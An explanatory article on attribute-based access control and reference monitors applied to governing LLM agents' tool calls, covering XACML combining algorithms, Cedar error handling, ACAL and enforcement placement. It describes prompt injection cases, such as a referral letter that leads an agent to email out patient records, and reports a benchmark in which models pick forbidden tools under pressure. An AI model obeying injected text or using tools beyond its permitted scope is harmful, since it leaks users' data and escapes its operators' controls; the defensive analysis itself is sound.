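# What attribute-based access control architectures teach about governing agent tool use

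## Access control, reference monitors and tool-calling agents

Access control is the part of computer security that determines whether a system allows or refuses a request from a person or program, such as a request to read a file, change a record or run a command. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) makes that decision by testing named facts, or attributes, about who is asking, for what action, on which resource and in what circumstances. Large organisations became interested in ABAC because they needed to share information with people they did not employ, and in December 2011 a US federal roadmap recommended it to government agencies for that purpose.

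AI agents built on large language models (LLMs) are a new kind of requester. They search databases, edit files and send email by issuing tool calls, which are structured requests that software outside the model executes. Tool calls closely resemble the requests that access control has handled for half a century, so existing mechanisms are an obvious choice for governing them, though it is less clear how well those mechanisms fit.

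### From lists of names to attributes

The subject is whoever or whatever makes a request. The resource is what the subject wants to use, such as a file, a database table or a device (much of the older literature calls it an "object"). The action is what the subject wants to do with the resource. A permission allows one form of access, so a subject may have permission to read a file but not to write to it. A policy is the set of rules that determines whether a request is allowed.

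Access control comes after authentication, which verifies who the subject is. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), allows autonomous services and applications to be subjects. However, it requires every operation a computer performs to be on behalf of a person or organisation with the authority to perform it. The principal is the person, organisation or program whose authority a request uses.

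One of their examples shows why attributes caught on. Nancy Smith, a nurse practitioner in a cardiology department, needs to view the medical records of heart patients. The simplest solution is to add her name to each folder's access control list, which names the people who may open it. This works until the staff changes. Someone must then add each new nurse to every relevant list and remove each nurse who leaves. The folder's owner considers Smith's job when adding her, but nothing prompts them to reconsider it when she moves to orthopaedics. People forget to remove names, so users accumulate privileges they no longer need.

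Role-based access control assigns privileges to roles and roles to users. The hospital defines a role for cardiology nurse practitioners, attaches the privileges to it and assigns Smith to it, so her transfer takes one change. When access depends on more than a job title, roles can multiply, a problem practitioners call "role explosion". Suppose the hospital wants only staff with up-to-date privacy training to open records, and only from inside the building. Using roles alone, it needs a separate role for each combination of conditions, such as trained cardiology nurse practitioners on site. With ten departments, four kinds of staff, trained or untrained, on site or off, the hospital has 160 roles, and someone must change Smith's role whenever she leaves the building.

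With attributes, the hospital can write a single rule that lets a nurse practitioner view a patient's record if the nurse's department matches the record's, the nurse's training is current and the request comes from inside the building. The mechanism looks up these values when the request arrives. If Smith transfers, the personnel office updates her department and the mechanism decides her next request differently, without anyone editing the rule or any record. The rule also covers new nurses whom the owner of the records has never heard of.

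Hu and colleagues define attribute-based access control (ABAC) as a method that grants or denies a subject's request to perform operations on objects based on attributes assigned to the subject and object, environment conditions, and policies written in terms of those attributes and conditions. Environment conditions, such as the time of day or the current threat level, belong to neither the subject nor the object. The abstract of their guide also includes attributes of the requested operation. Older schemes are roughly special cases of ABAC that test a single attribute, which is identity in an access control list and role in a role-based system. ABAC can combine as many attributes as the policy language and available data allow. Standards such as XACML divide the work among separate components that make decisions, enforce them, fetch attributes and manage policies.

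The case for ABAC is a bit less one-sided than the hospital example suggests. Hu and colleagues accept that lists and roles can reach the same ends, though demonstrating that the result meets the original requirement costs more. They also state that they do not compare ABAC's cost and effectiveness with those of the alternatives in their guide. ABAC moves the work of keeping access up to date into the attributes, so somebody still has to keep Smith's training record accurate.

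### The reference monitor

Even a good access rule does not protect a record if a program can read the record without being checked against the rule. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, gives the standard account of the properties the checking mechanism must have. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would be writing their own programs on it. Earlier defences had concentrated on keeping outsiders away from the machine, but Anderson's panel assumed that the attacker was already a legitimate user.

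"Tiger teams", groups assigned to break into computer systems, had succeeded in every attempt on the systems then on sale that the panel knew of. Anderson pointed out that a failed attempt would only have left a system's security unknown. The panel wanted a design that could be shown to be secure, and it built its proposal around the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any data, program or device against a list of the types of reference the user is authorised to make. The list is like a table with subjects down the side, objects along the top, and the permitted types of reference, such as read or write, in each cell.

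Anderson set three requirements for any real implementation:

- It must always be invoked. If designers suspend the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the mechanism, the mechanism's verdicts mean nothing.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases, or that it always runs.

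The Honeywell HIS 635, a machine of the period, shows how a system can fall short of these requirements. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, acting as a kind of reference monitor. But to read input or write output, the program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with the memory check switched off, so the check did not always run. If GCOS III itself is counted as the checking mechanism, then the mechanism and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Anderson considered the record of successful break-ins sufficient evidence that the system did not resist tampering.

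The concept assumes that something else has identified the users correctly, protected the communication lines and kept the hardware working. Anderson also drew a distinction that matters for agents, between giving users a fixed set of operations, which is much easier to guard, and letting them run any program. He thought a reasonably secure system was possible even on existing Honeywell machines if users could only submit database queries and could not do general programming, although a trap door hidden in the underlying software would remain a risk.

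### Four principles for protection mechanisms

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder collected eight design principles for protection mechanisms, which they presented as warnings rather than absolute rules. Nobody knew how to build a large system without security flaws, but the principles tended to reduce the number of flaws and the harm each could do. Four of them recur in work on agents.

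Complete mediation means that every access to every object must be checked for authority. It spells out Anderson's requirement that the monitor always run, covering start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. It also requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request. And it casts doubt on the common practice of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because that result is wrong if somebody's authority has since changed.

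Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as small and simple as possible. Saltzer and Schroeder argue for it because normal use does not reveal security flaws the way it reveals ordinary bugs. Someone using a program that prints the wrong total will probably notice the error, but normal users will not notice an unwanted path to a protected file, because they do not look for one. Finding it requires inspecting the software line by line, which is practical only when the software is small.

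Least privilege means that every program and every user should operate with only the privileges needed to do the job. The principle mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

The fourth principle, fail-safe defaults, is to refuse access unless the request meets conditions listed in the policy. If the hospital forgets to write a rule for its psychiatric records, they stay closed. The argument for this default is that a faulty rule for granting access tends to shut out someone who should get in, and that person complains, while a faulty rule for excluding people tends to let someone through unnoticed.

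### How an agent calls a tool

An LLM on its own takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, a study of the source code of eleven agent systems, define an agent as a model plus a harness, the harness being the software around the model that supplies what it lacks. The term is still loose, as *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) acknowledges, but the basic cycle is much the same everywhere:

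1. The harness assembles the context, meaning all the text the model will work from. It typically includes standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and a record of the task so far.
2. The model processes the context and produces output. That may be an answer for the user, or it may be a proposed tool call with the name of a tool and its arguments, such as a database search for a particular patient.
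3. The harness executes the call, or declines to.
4. The harness adds the result to the context and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches a limit.

According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent, an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in response to one user message, and the prompt grows as the conversation does. Eventually, much of the text in the prompt may come from tools rather than the user.

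Harnesses vary widely in their tools and safety controls. At the small end of Barbaste and colleagues' sample, Mini-SWE-Agent consists of about 100 lines of code around a single tool, while Anthropic's Claude Code has 43 tools. The number of tools is a poor guide to what an agent can do, though, because Mini-SWE-Agent's one tool is a command shell, which can run almost any program on the machine. Mini-SWE-Agent's safety controls only limit cost and the number of steps, whereas OpenAI's Codex combines policy rules, a second LLM that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox, an operating-system barrier around whatever the agent runs.

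The model only proposes actions and the harness executes them, so a check can be placed between the two steps. The definition in *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) requires an agent harness to have at least one limit, verification step or deterministic action that does not depend on the model following instructions. A prompt instruction not to delete files would not meet this requirement.

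Many tools now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A server offers the tools, and a client on the agent's side connects to it and requests a list giving each tool's name, description and argument schema. When the model selects a tool, the client sends the name and arguments to the server and passes the result back to the model. Eight of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied support the protocol. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced a new version in July 2026 and reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. The new version puts the tool's name in a header of each web request, so that a gateway can authorise calls without parsing their contents. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*,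 considers MCP tools easier to audit and control than a shell with internet access. However, the protocol does not supply an access policy. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), servers must implement "proper access controls" but decide what those are, and a human "should" always be able to deny a call. Clients must also treat a tool's annotations, which describe its behaviour, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

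Prompt injection occurs when an agent treats text in material it reads as an instruction. For example, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page, the page contains a sentence telling the reader to send the user's files to some address, and the agent sends them. This works because the user's request and the web page both reach the model as text in the same context, and the model has no dependable way to tell which text it should follow. The attacker needs no password or access to the user's machine because the agent already has access. This makes the agent a confused deputy, a program that someone without authority tricks into using its own authority. In a March post on tool annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026) described any agent with unrestrained shell access as "one injected instruction away from exfiltration" (sending private data out). The post places the risk in the whole session,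 since users routinely combine tools from several servers and a dangerous chain of tool calls may run through all of them.

### What the older designs took for granted

Suppose the hospital gives Nancy Smith an agent that works with her authority, and she asks it to summarise the day's referral letters. One letter contains an injected instruction to collect the records of heart patients and email them to an outside address. When the agent calls the records tool, the rule permits the call because the subject is a trained nurse practitioner in cardiology, the action is viewing, the resource is a heart patient's record and the request comes from inside the building. The agent's call to the email tool is also permitted, because Smith has permission to send email. Even a reference monitor that ran on every call, had not been tampered with and had been verified line by line by experts would allow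 both calls, unless somebody had written a rule about the combination.

Anderson's panel expected hostile and arbitrary programs, but it assumed that the monitor would only have to check a short list of operations on identified objects, and that each program would run on behalf of a known user whose authority set its limits. Both assumptions are weaker for agents. The tools on an MCP server may change over time, and if one of an agent's tools is a shell, a list of its tools doesn't come close to covering what it can do. The agent still acts for a known user, but it may take a particular action because of a letter from a stranger.

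Some of the old advice applies unchanged. The Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation recommends that an MCP server's credentials give access only to what its tools need, which is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege. It is harder to determine how much the classical architecture can still guarantee when the subject is a program that composes its actions at run time, influenced by whatever it reads.

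## How a policy request is decided

A purchasing clerk asks an agent to send a file to a vendor, and the agent calls its e-mail tool with the vendor's address and the file attached. Company rule A permits purchasing staff to write to registered vendors, and rule B forbids sending confidential files outside the company. If the file is confidential, the rules conflict and the policy system needs a way to resolve the conflict. If nobody can find out whether the file is confidential, the right outcome is less obvious, and policy systems handle the case differently.

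OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) specifies how to decide a request in enough detail that a reader can work out the decision by hand. OASIS is an industry standards body, and XACML is its language for writing access policies in XML, a text format built from nested tags. The standard also describes the components that handle a request, and its names for them have spread well beyond the systems that use XACML.

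### The path of a request

The enforcement point (PEP) intercepts requests and carries out decisions. The decision point (PDP) evaluates the policy. Information points (PIPs) supply attribute values, and administrators write policies at the administration point (PAP). A context handler translates between the formats that the other components use. The clerk's e-mail passes through them like this:

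1. Before any request arrives, administrators write rules A and B at the administration point and make them available to the decision point.
2. The agent issues the tool call, and the enforcement point in front of the e-mail tool intercepts it.
3. The enforcement point passes the request to the context handler in the tool's own format, along with any attributes it already has, such as the clerk's login name.
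4. The context handler rewrites the request in a standard form, the request context, which sorts attributes into categories such as subject, resource, action and environment. It sends this to the decision point.
5. The decision point needs the clerk's department, the vendor's registration and the file's classification, so it asks the context handler for them.
6. The context handler gets the values from information points, here the personnel database, the vendor register and the document store, and passes them on.
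7. The decision point evaluates the policy and returns its decision to the context handler, which translates it back into the tool's format for the enforcement point.
8. The enforcement point carries out any duties attached to the decision, then sends the e-mail or blocks it.

Once the decision point has tested an attribute, such as a file's classification, it must use the same value for the rest of that evaluation.

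A request can describe several subjects, each in its own category. The standard categories include "intermediary subject" and "recipient subject", so the request context could list the clerk, the agent and the vendor separately, and a rule could restrict the clerk's agent more than the clerk. However, a decision point only has to support the category for the subject who wants access.

### Why decision and enforcement are separate

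OASIS begins its argument for the split with how large companies used to manage security. Administrators configured the mail system, the remote-access system and the external network separately, each to approximate the company's policy. Changing the policy was expensive and unreliable, and getting an overall view of the safeguards in force was almost impossible. With a shared decision point, administrators write rule B once, and it covers the e-mail tool, the file-sharing tool and any other tool with an enforcement point in front of it. They can also analyse the policy without studying each tool, because the context handler deals with the differences in format.

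The split should help meet Anderson's requirement that the checking mechanism be small enough to analyse, because it puts the decision logic in one component that does nothing else. XACML's very long list of mandatory functions makes it harder to keep that component small.

According to OASIS, the enforcement point depends on the decision point to evaluate policies correctly, which requires correct inputs, and the decision point depends on the administration point for appropriate policies. Nothing else in the authorisation system depends on the enforcement point. Other components may collect data from it but must verify that data themselves. Yet the system protects nothing unless the enforcement point enforces the decisions. A decision point cannot detect that an enforcement point ignored a Deny, or that a tool call went through without a request for a decision. Complete mediation therefore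 depends on where the enforcement points are and whether they work, not on the quality of the policy.

Separate components also have to exchange messages. OASIS assumes an attacker can read, insert, delete and modify these messages, and XACML itself doesn't keep them confidential. An enforcement point that doesn't authenticate its decision point might accept a forged Permit. An attacker might also record a genuine Permit and replay it. OASIS recommends safeguards against both but leaves the choice of mechanism to implementers.

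### Rules, policies and the four results

A rule has an effect, either Permit or Deny. It usually has a target, a set of simple matches that pick out the requests the rule applies to. It may also have a condition, a more flexible true-or-false expression that narrows the rule further. Rule B's effect is Deny. Its target could contain three matches: the action is sending, the recipient is outside the company, and the file's classification is "confidential".

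The decision point evaluates a rule as follows:

- If the target matches and the condition is true, the rule's value is its effect. A rule without a target uses that of the policy around it, and a missing condition counts as true.
- If the target does not match, or the condition is false, the value is NotApplicable.
- If an error prevents the decision point from evaluating the target, or from evaluating the condition of a rule whose target matches, the value is Indeterminate.

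A policy groups rules under its own target and specifies a combining algorithm, which turns the rules' values into one result. A policy set does the same for policies. Combining matters because different people may write different parts. In OASIS's privacy example, the owner of personal information decides some aspects of who may see it, and the organisation that holds it decides others.

The decision point returns one of four results. Permit and Deny have their ordinary meanings. NotApplicable means the decision point found no policy covering the request. Indeterminate means it could not reach a decision, perhaps because a value was missing, a policy contained a syntax error or a calculation divided by zero.

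When a policy refers to an attribute, the decision point receives a "bag" that can hold several values or none. If the policy's author sets MustBePresent to true, a missing value produces Indeterminate. If the author sets it to false, the decision point continues with an empty bag, and any match against that bag is false.

### How the algorithms combine rules

Some errors matter more than others. If a rule that could only have permitted the request fails, and another rule permits it anyway, the failure makes no difference. XACML 3.0 therefore records what a failed rule or policy might have returned:

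- Indeterminate{D} means that it could have been Deny but not Permit.
- Indeterminate{P} means that it could have been Permit but not Deny.
- Indeterminate{DP} means that it could have been either.

When a rule fails to evaluate, the decision point labels its Indeterminate result with the rule's effect, P for Permit or D for Deny. If the failure is in a policy's target, the decision point works out what the policy's contents would have returned and labels the policy to match, so a policy whose rules combine to Permit becomes Indeterminate{P}. The decision point uses these labels only internally and returns a plain Indeterminate in its response.

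Deny-overrides gives a Deny priority over a Permit, and permit-overrides does the reverse. Both work down a list of cases and stop at the first that fits:

| Order | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any Deny gives Deny | Any Permit gives Permit |
| 2 | Any Indeterminate{DP} gives Indeterminate{DP} | Any Indeterminate{DP} gives Indeterminate{DP} |
| 3 | Indeterminate{D} together with a Permit or an Indeterminate{P} gives Indeterminate{DP} | Indeterminate{P} together with a Deny or an Indeterminate{D} gives Indeterminate{DP} |
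| 4 | Any Indeterminate{D} gives Indeterminate{D} | Any Indeterminate{P} gives Indeterminate{P} |
| 5 | Any Permit gives Permit | Any Deny gives Deny |
| 6 | Any Indeterminate{P} gives Indeterminate{P} | Any Indeterminate{D} gives Indeterminate{D} |
| 7 | Otherwise NotApplicable | Otherwise NotApplicable |

A policy under deny-overrides might have two rules, one that returns Permit and one that fails with Indeterminate{D}. Without the error, the second rule would either have denied the request, making the result Deny, or not applied, making it Permit. Since either was possible, the third case gives Indeterminate{DP}. If the failed rule had been a permit rule, its failure could not have changed the result, so the fifth case gives Permit.

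First-applicable evaluates the rules in the order the policy lists them and returns the first result that is Permit, Deny or Indeterminate. If no rule gives one of these results, it returns NotApplicable. It doesn't track whether an Indeterminate is {D}, {P} or {DP}, so an algorithm that does must treat first-applicable's Indeterminate as Indeterminate{DP}.

Deny-unless-permit returns Permit if any rule returns Permit, and Deny in every other case. It never returns NotApplicable or Indeterminate. Permit-unless-deny returns Deny if any rule returns Deny, and Permit in every other case, including when every rule has failed.

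### The vendor e-mail when a lookup fails

Suppose the clerk works in purchasing, the vendor is on the register, and the document store that holds the file's classification is down. The context handler supplies no value, so the attribute counts as missing. Rule A returns Permit. Rule B returns Indeterminate{D} if its author made the classification a required attribute, and NotApplicable if it was optional. The table gives the decision in both cases, and in a third where the lookup works and the file is confidential.

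| Combining algorithm | Lookup works, file is confidential | Lookup fails, attribute required | Lookup fails, attribute optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny | Indeterminate | Permit |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| First-applicable, rule A listed first | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| First-applicable, rule B listed first | Deny | Indeterminate | Permit |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |

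In three of the five rows, rule B has no effect because the result is rule A's Permit even when the file is known to be confidential. Whoever tests the policy should catch this mistake in the choice of algorithm the first time they try a confidential file. Deny-unless-permit is the easiest algorithm to choose by mistake because its name sounds strict.

The enforcement point then has to act on the decision. OASIS defines three types, which differ in how they handle anything other than a clear Permit or Deny. Leaving aside any duties attached to the decision, they treat the e-mail like this:

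| Decision | Base | Deny-biased | Permit-biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | Sends | Sends | Sends |
| Deny | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| NotApplicable | Undefined | Blocks | Sends |
| Indeterminate | Undefined | Blocks | Sends |

Combining the five rows of the first table with the two ways to mark the attribute and the three types of enforcement point gives thirty possible cases for the failed lookup. The e-mail goes out in twenty-six, the enforcement point blocks it in two, and the standard doesn't define what happens in the other two. According to the security discussion later in the same document, an enforcement point must refuse access without an explicit Permit. That discussion is non-normative, however, and it contradicts the definitions of the base and permit-biased types. An engineer who reads only that passage could easily conclude that every compliant enforcement point fails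 safe.

The worst result in the first table comes from combining deny-overrides with an optional attribute. The policy looks right and blocks confidential files while the document store is running, but when the store goes down, the same file gets a Permit. The decision point accepts an empty bag as a valid value, so it reports no error and returns the same Permit it would for a harmless file. Even a deny-biased enforcement point then sends the e-mail. First-applicable fails in the same way when rule B comes first.

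A permit-biased enforcement point also releases the file when a required attribute is missing, but the decision point has returned Indeterminate, which somebody can log or act on. The decision point can also return a "missing attribute" status that names the attribute it needed. The enforcement point may then find the value elsewhere and resubmit the request. The decision point must not list an attribute for which the original request already supplied a value, which prevents an endless loop of requests.

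Besides MustBePresent, the context handler's response and the way a rule is written affect what happens when a value is missing. If the context handler reports an error instead of supplying nothing, a match gives Indeterminate even for an optional attribute. If rule B tests the classification in a condition, the result depends on the function used. XACML's function for extracting the only value from a bag gives Indeterminate when the bag is empty, while a function that tests whether "confidential" is in the bag gives false. Two similar-looking versions of rule B can therefore behave differently during an outage.

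OASIS warns about negative rules, such as a policy that allows access unless the subject is a credit risk. If the decision point doesn't learn that somebody is a credit risk, that person gets in. The attribute might be missing because the server that supplies it failed or because somebody took the server down on purpose. In some environments, people can also use privacy controls to suppress the attribute themselves. OASIS notes that some authorities advise against negative rules altogether. It still allows them because they can be very efficient, but recommends avoiding them where possible.

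To fix its policy, the company can require the classification, use deny-overrides and install a deny-biased enforcement point. If it doesn't control the enforcement point, it can put the deny-overrides policy inside a policy set that uses deny-unless-permit. The inner policy then returns Indeterminate, and the outer set turns that into Deny, which all three types of enforcement point enforce. OASIS recommends deny-unless-permit at the top of a policy structure, where it guarantees a definite answer.

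Both fixes depend on the author remembering to require the attribute. A more reliable fix is to rewrite rule A to permit purchasing staff to send registered vendors files classified as "public" or "shareable". A file with no classification then does not get a Permit, whether or not the author marked the attribute as required and whichever of the algorithms in the table combines the rules. The company would still need a deny-biased enforcement point or the outer policy set to turn a NotApplicable or Indeterminate into a refusal. The drawback is that somebody has to classify every file before the agent can send it.

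Older versions of the standard were safer in one respect. Under the original deny-overrides algorithm for combining policies, an Indeterminate from any policy produced a Deny. If the company had put rules A and B in separate policies and required the classification, the decision point itself would have refused the e-mail. The current algorithm returns Indeterminate and leaves the enforcement point to allow or refuse the e-mail. Version 3.0 keeps the old algorithm, labeled "legacy", and a company that switches to the new one should check how its enforcement points handle errors.

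OASIS notes that many web servers treat NotApplicable as Permit, so a request gets through whenever no deny rule matches it. A web address can spell the same path in several ways, for instance by replacing letters with numeric codes, and a rule that matches only one spelling misses the others. File paths in an agent's tool calls have the same problem. OASIS strongly recommends against treating NotApplicable as Permit where requests may arrive in any legal syntax, unless the matching is very carefully designed. It generally advises adding a policy that denies any request that no other policy covers, which amounts to Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default.

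### Obligations and advice

A decision can come with an obligation, which is an operation that the enforcement point should perform when it carries out the decision. Rule A could carry an obligation to record each file sent to a vendor, or to show the clerk the message and wait for confirmation. A base or deny-biased enforcement point may act on a Permit only if it understands the attached obligations and can and will carry them out. If the e-mail tool's enforcement point cannot ask the clerk for confirmation, it has to block the message. A decision can also come with advice, which is supplementary information that the enforcement point can safely ignore.

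Each obligation names the effect that triggers it. The decision point returns the obligation only if the result at every level, from the rule to the outermost policy set, matches the final decision. It therefore drops an obligation attached to rule A if rule B changes the decision to Deny. Obligations never accompany a NotApplicable or Indeterminate result, so a company can't use them to log failed lookups. If the decision point can't work out a value that a triggered obligation needs, such as the address of the clerk's manager, the whole rule becomes Indeterminate.

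Identical requests can also return different obligations. The ordinary deny-overrides algorithm may process rules in any order and stops at the first Deny, so when two rules deny a request, it may return the obligations of only one. The ordered version removes this variation, so a company whose audit trail relies on obligations should probably use it.

XACML does not define any standard obligations, so the policy's author and whoever builds the enforcement point have to agree in advance on what each one means. A permit-biased enforcement point can act on a Permit without carrying out its obligations, but can enforce a Deny only if it can carry them out. Read literally, this means that if a Deny comes with an obligation to write to the audit log and the enforcement point cannot do so, it has to let the request through, so this type seems a poor choice for controlling access to an agent's tools.

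### How Cedar decides

Cedar, a newer policy language developed at Amazon Web Services (AWS), removes most of these choices. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* covers Cedar's use in AgentCore, a platform for running agents, where a policy's conditions can test the parameters of a tool call. Each Cedar policy is roughly what XACML calls a rule. It permits or forbids, and specifies a principal, an action, a resource and optional conditions.

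*How We Built Cedar* (2024) defines the result as Allow if at least one permit policy is satisfied and no forbid policy is, and as Deny otherwise. *Cedar* (2024), an earlier paper on the language, gives the example of a to-do list application in which a general policy permits users to create lists and another forbids interns to do so. An intern's request to create a list satisfies both policies, so Cedar returns Deny. Policy order makes no difference, and evaluation always terminates with the same answer for the same inputs. Cedar has no alternative algorithm that someone could choose by mistake, and it returns only Allow or Deny, so the enforcement point has no undefined cases to handle.

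Error handling is the weak point in how Cedar decides requests. According to the Cedar security guide, Cedar ignores any policy that produces an error. The source code of Cedar 4.11.0 records the error and counts the policy as not satisfied. In XACML's terms, Cedar uses deny-overrides, treats a rule that produces an error as NotApplicable, and turns a final NotApplicable into Deny.

Cedar skips a policy that produces an error. This is safe for a permit policy, because losing one can only reduce access, but skipping a forbid policy can allow a request it was meant to block. Suppose the company writes rule B in Cedar as a policy that forbids sending a file outside when `resource.classification == "confidential"`. If the file has no classification, the comparison produces an error, Cedar skips the policy, rule A is satisfied and the result is Allow. Default deny does not help, because it applies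 only when no permit policy is satisfied. Cedar does record the error, so an application that checks for errors could refuse the request itself.

Cedar's validator partly addresses this by comparing policies with a declared schema before anyone uses them. It flags any policy that uses an optional attribute without first checking that the attribute exists. The obvious repair to rule B passes validation but allows the e-mail. It makes the rule forbid sending when `resource has classification && resource.classification == "confidential"`. If the classification is missing, the existence check is false, so the forbid policy does not apply. The rule also no longer produces an error, which was the only sign that something was wrong.

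The policy works if it instead forbids sending *unless* `resource has classification && resource.classification != "confidential"`, because a missing classification then triggers it. The company could also make the attribute mandatory in the schema, but the application still has to gather the values before it requests a decision, because Cedar policies cannot read files or use the network. The company would also need to decide what the application does when the document store doesn't respond.

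Automatic checks for errors can miss the same problem. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an LLM drafts Cedar policies and a verifier tests them against requirements that a reviewer has approved. One test checks that the policy never produces a runtime error. That test alone would reject the original rule B but accept the repaired version that lets unclassified files out. The verifier would reject the repaired version only if someone had thought to write a requirement about unclassified files.

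### ACAL, the proposed successor to XACML

In February 2026 the committee behind XACML published a draft of a successor, OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026). The draft describes it as essentially a version of XACML 3.0's model that no longer depends on XML. Policies and requests can be in JSON, YAML or XML. The JSON option suits agents, whose tool calls usually arrive in that format.

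Many of ACAL's other changes simplify XACML. ACAL merges policies and policy sets into one construct that can contain both rules and other policies. Rules no longer have targets, so all their tests go into the condition. Obligations and advice become two kinds of "notice", distinguished by a single property. Short names can replace the long identifiers that make XACML policies tiring to read. ACAL keeps the components, the four results and the algorithms described above, and still leaves the behaviour of the base enforcement point undefined. It drops the legacy algorithms, including the one that turned a failed policy into a Deny.

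Companies with existing policies will have to convert them carefully. ACAL swaps the order of the arguments in several text-matching functions, including those that test whether one piece of text contains or begins with another. A conversion that changes only the format could produce a rule that looks correct but tests the wrong thing. The ACAL draft is also unfinished, and one section is marked as needing a major rewrite.

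The change that matters most for the vendor e-mail is that ACAL makes the MustBePresent setting optional, with false as the default. XACML 3.0's schema requires authors to state it every time they refer to an attribute, and ACAL drops that requirement to simplify the declaration in most cases. Suppose an author writes rule B to test whether the file's classifications include "confidential" and leaves the setting out. If the document store is down, the lookup returns an empty bag, so the test is false. Under deny-overrides, the agent's e-mail then goes out with an ordinary Permit.

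## Where the check is placed in an agent system

An online retailer has a customer service agent that issues refunds through an outside payment company, and the retailer wants to keep each refund under $500. It has to decide where to enforce that limit. It can put the limit in the prompt, as an instruction to the model. It can add a hook, which is a function the harness runs before each tool call. It can send tool calls through a gateway, a separate server between the agent and its tools. Or it can rely on a check at the resource itself, here the payment company's system.

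| Place | Information available to the check | Who controls it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | All the text in the model's context | Whoever writes the prompt, though any other text in the context can affect the result | The harness runs the forbidden call |
| Hook in the harness | The tool's name and arguments, the user's session and possibly earlier calls | Whoever runs the agent | If the harness skips the hook, the call runs. If the policy service is down, the hook's settings decide |
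| Gateway | The tool's name and arguments, and the identity in the caller's token | Usually the organisation that runs the agent, often through a separate security team | An outage stops the calls that need the gateway, but a gateway left in test mode blocks nothing |
| Resource | The record itself and the credential that came with the request | The resource's owner | Callers can do whatever their credentials allow |

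### Guards on the caller's side

Classical enforcement points usually guard a resource for its owner. For example, a hospital puts a check in front of its records, and the check applies to every program that requests a record. Many agent guards instead run on the caller's side, where they restrict one organisation's agents for that organisation's benefit.

The retailer has to stop a disallowed refund request before it leaves the retailer's system, because it can't install its own enforcement point in the payment company's. The payment company has no $500 rule, so it will probably pay a $5,000 refund if the request arrives with the retailer's valid key.

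The payment company can't rely on this guard, because it can't tell whether a request passed a check at the retailer, and its next customer may not have a check at all. The guard protects the retailer only while the agent has no other way to use the key.

A gateway can work on the resource side or the agent side, depending on which programs have to go through it. If the retailer puts one in front of its order database and every program has to use it, the gateway is an ordinary resource-side guard. If only the retailer's agents go through it, it restricts those agents, but other programs can still reach the database directly.

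### Telling the model which tools it may use

The easiest way to add the check is to write an instruction in the prompt. In its guidance for agent builders, *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*, AWS considers this insufficient because adversarial wording or prompt injection can override the instruction. Uppala (2026) measured how often such instructions fail in *Prompts Don't Protect*.

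Uppala assembled 507 tools in MCP format, covering services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, and tagged each with a domain such as payments, identity or analytics. The test used 200 handwritten tasks that tempt an agent from one domain to use a tool from another. Fifty tasks name the forbidden operation, fifty only imply it, fifty claim special authority, and fifty pair a permitted step with a forbidden one. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer asks an analytics agent for an urgent $5,000 refund.

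Each model attempted every task under three conditions:

- With no guidance, it received the tools of both domains, between 71 and 182 of them, and no indication that any were off limits.
- With an allowlist, it received the same tools and a prompt that named the permitted ones and forbade all others.
- With filtering, a proxy removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model received it.

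The table gives the share of tasks in which the model selected a forbidden tool.

| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Filtering by the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |

Only the allowlist column tests prompting. Without guidance, nobody had told the models that any tool was forbidden, so picking the most relevant one was sensible. The paper's abstract says models select forbidden tools in 48–68% of cases "even when explicitly instructed not to", but those figures come from the runs without guidance. So does the paper's most alarming figure, a 96% failure rate for Haiku when a task claimed special authority. With the allowlist, that rate was 22%.

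Even so, the allowlist was unreliable. It nearly solved the problem for Llama but did little for Qwen, which chose a forbidden tool in 58% of the tasks that only implied the forbidden operation. Uppala tried only one wording of the prompt. Another might work better, but an operator would have to test it on every new model.

### Hiding the forbidden tools

The proxy relies on discovery filtering, which means leaving forbidden tools out of the list it gives an agent. The agent presents a signed token containing its role. The proxy looks up which tags that role may use and returns only the tools with a matching tag. It checks again when a call arrives, because a model can name a tool that was not on its list, either by guessing or because injected text supplied the name.

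The 0% follows from the design, because the forbidden tools were not on the list and no model could have selected one, however easily it could be manipulated. The guarantee depends on correct tags, a trustworthy token issuer and an untampered tool registry. The check uses only the agent's role and the tool's tag, which is about as simple as ABAC gets. It could prevent an analytics agent from issuing any refunds, but it could not enforce the retailer's $500 limit, which depends on an argument of the call.

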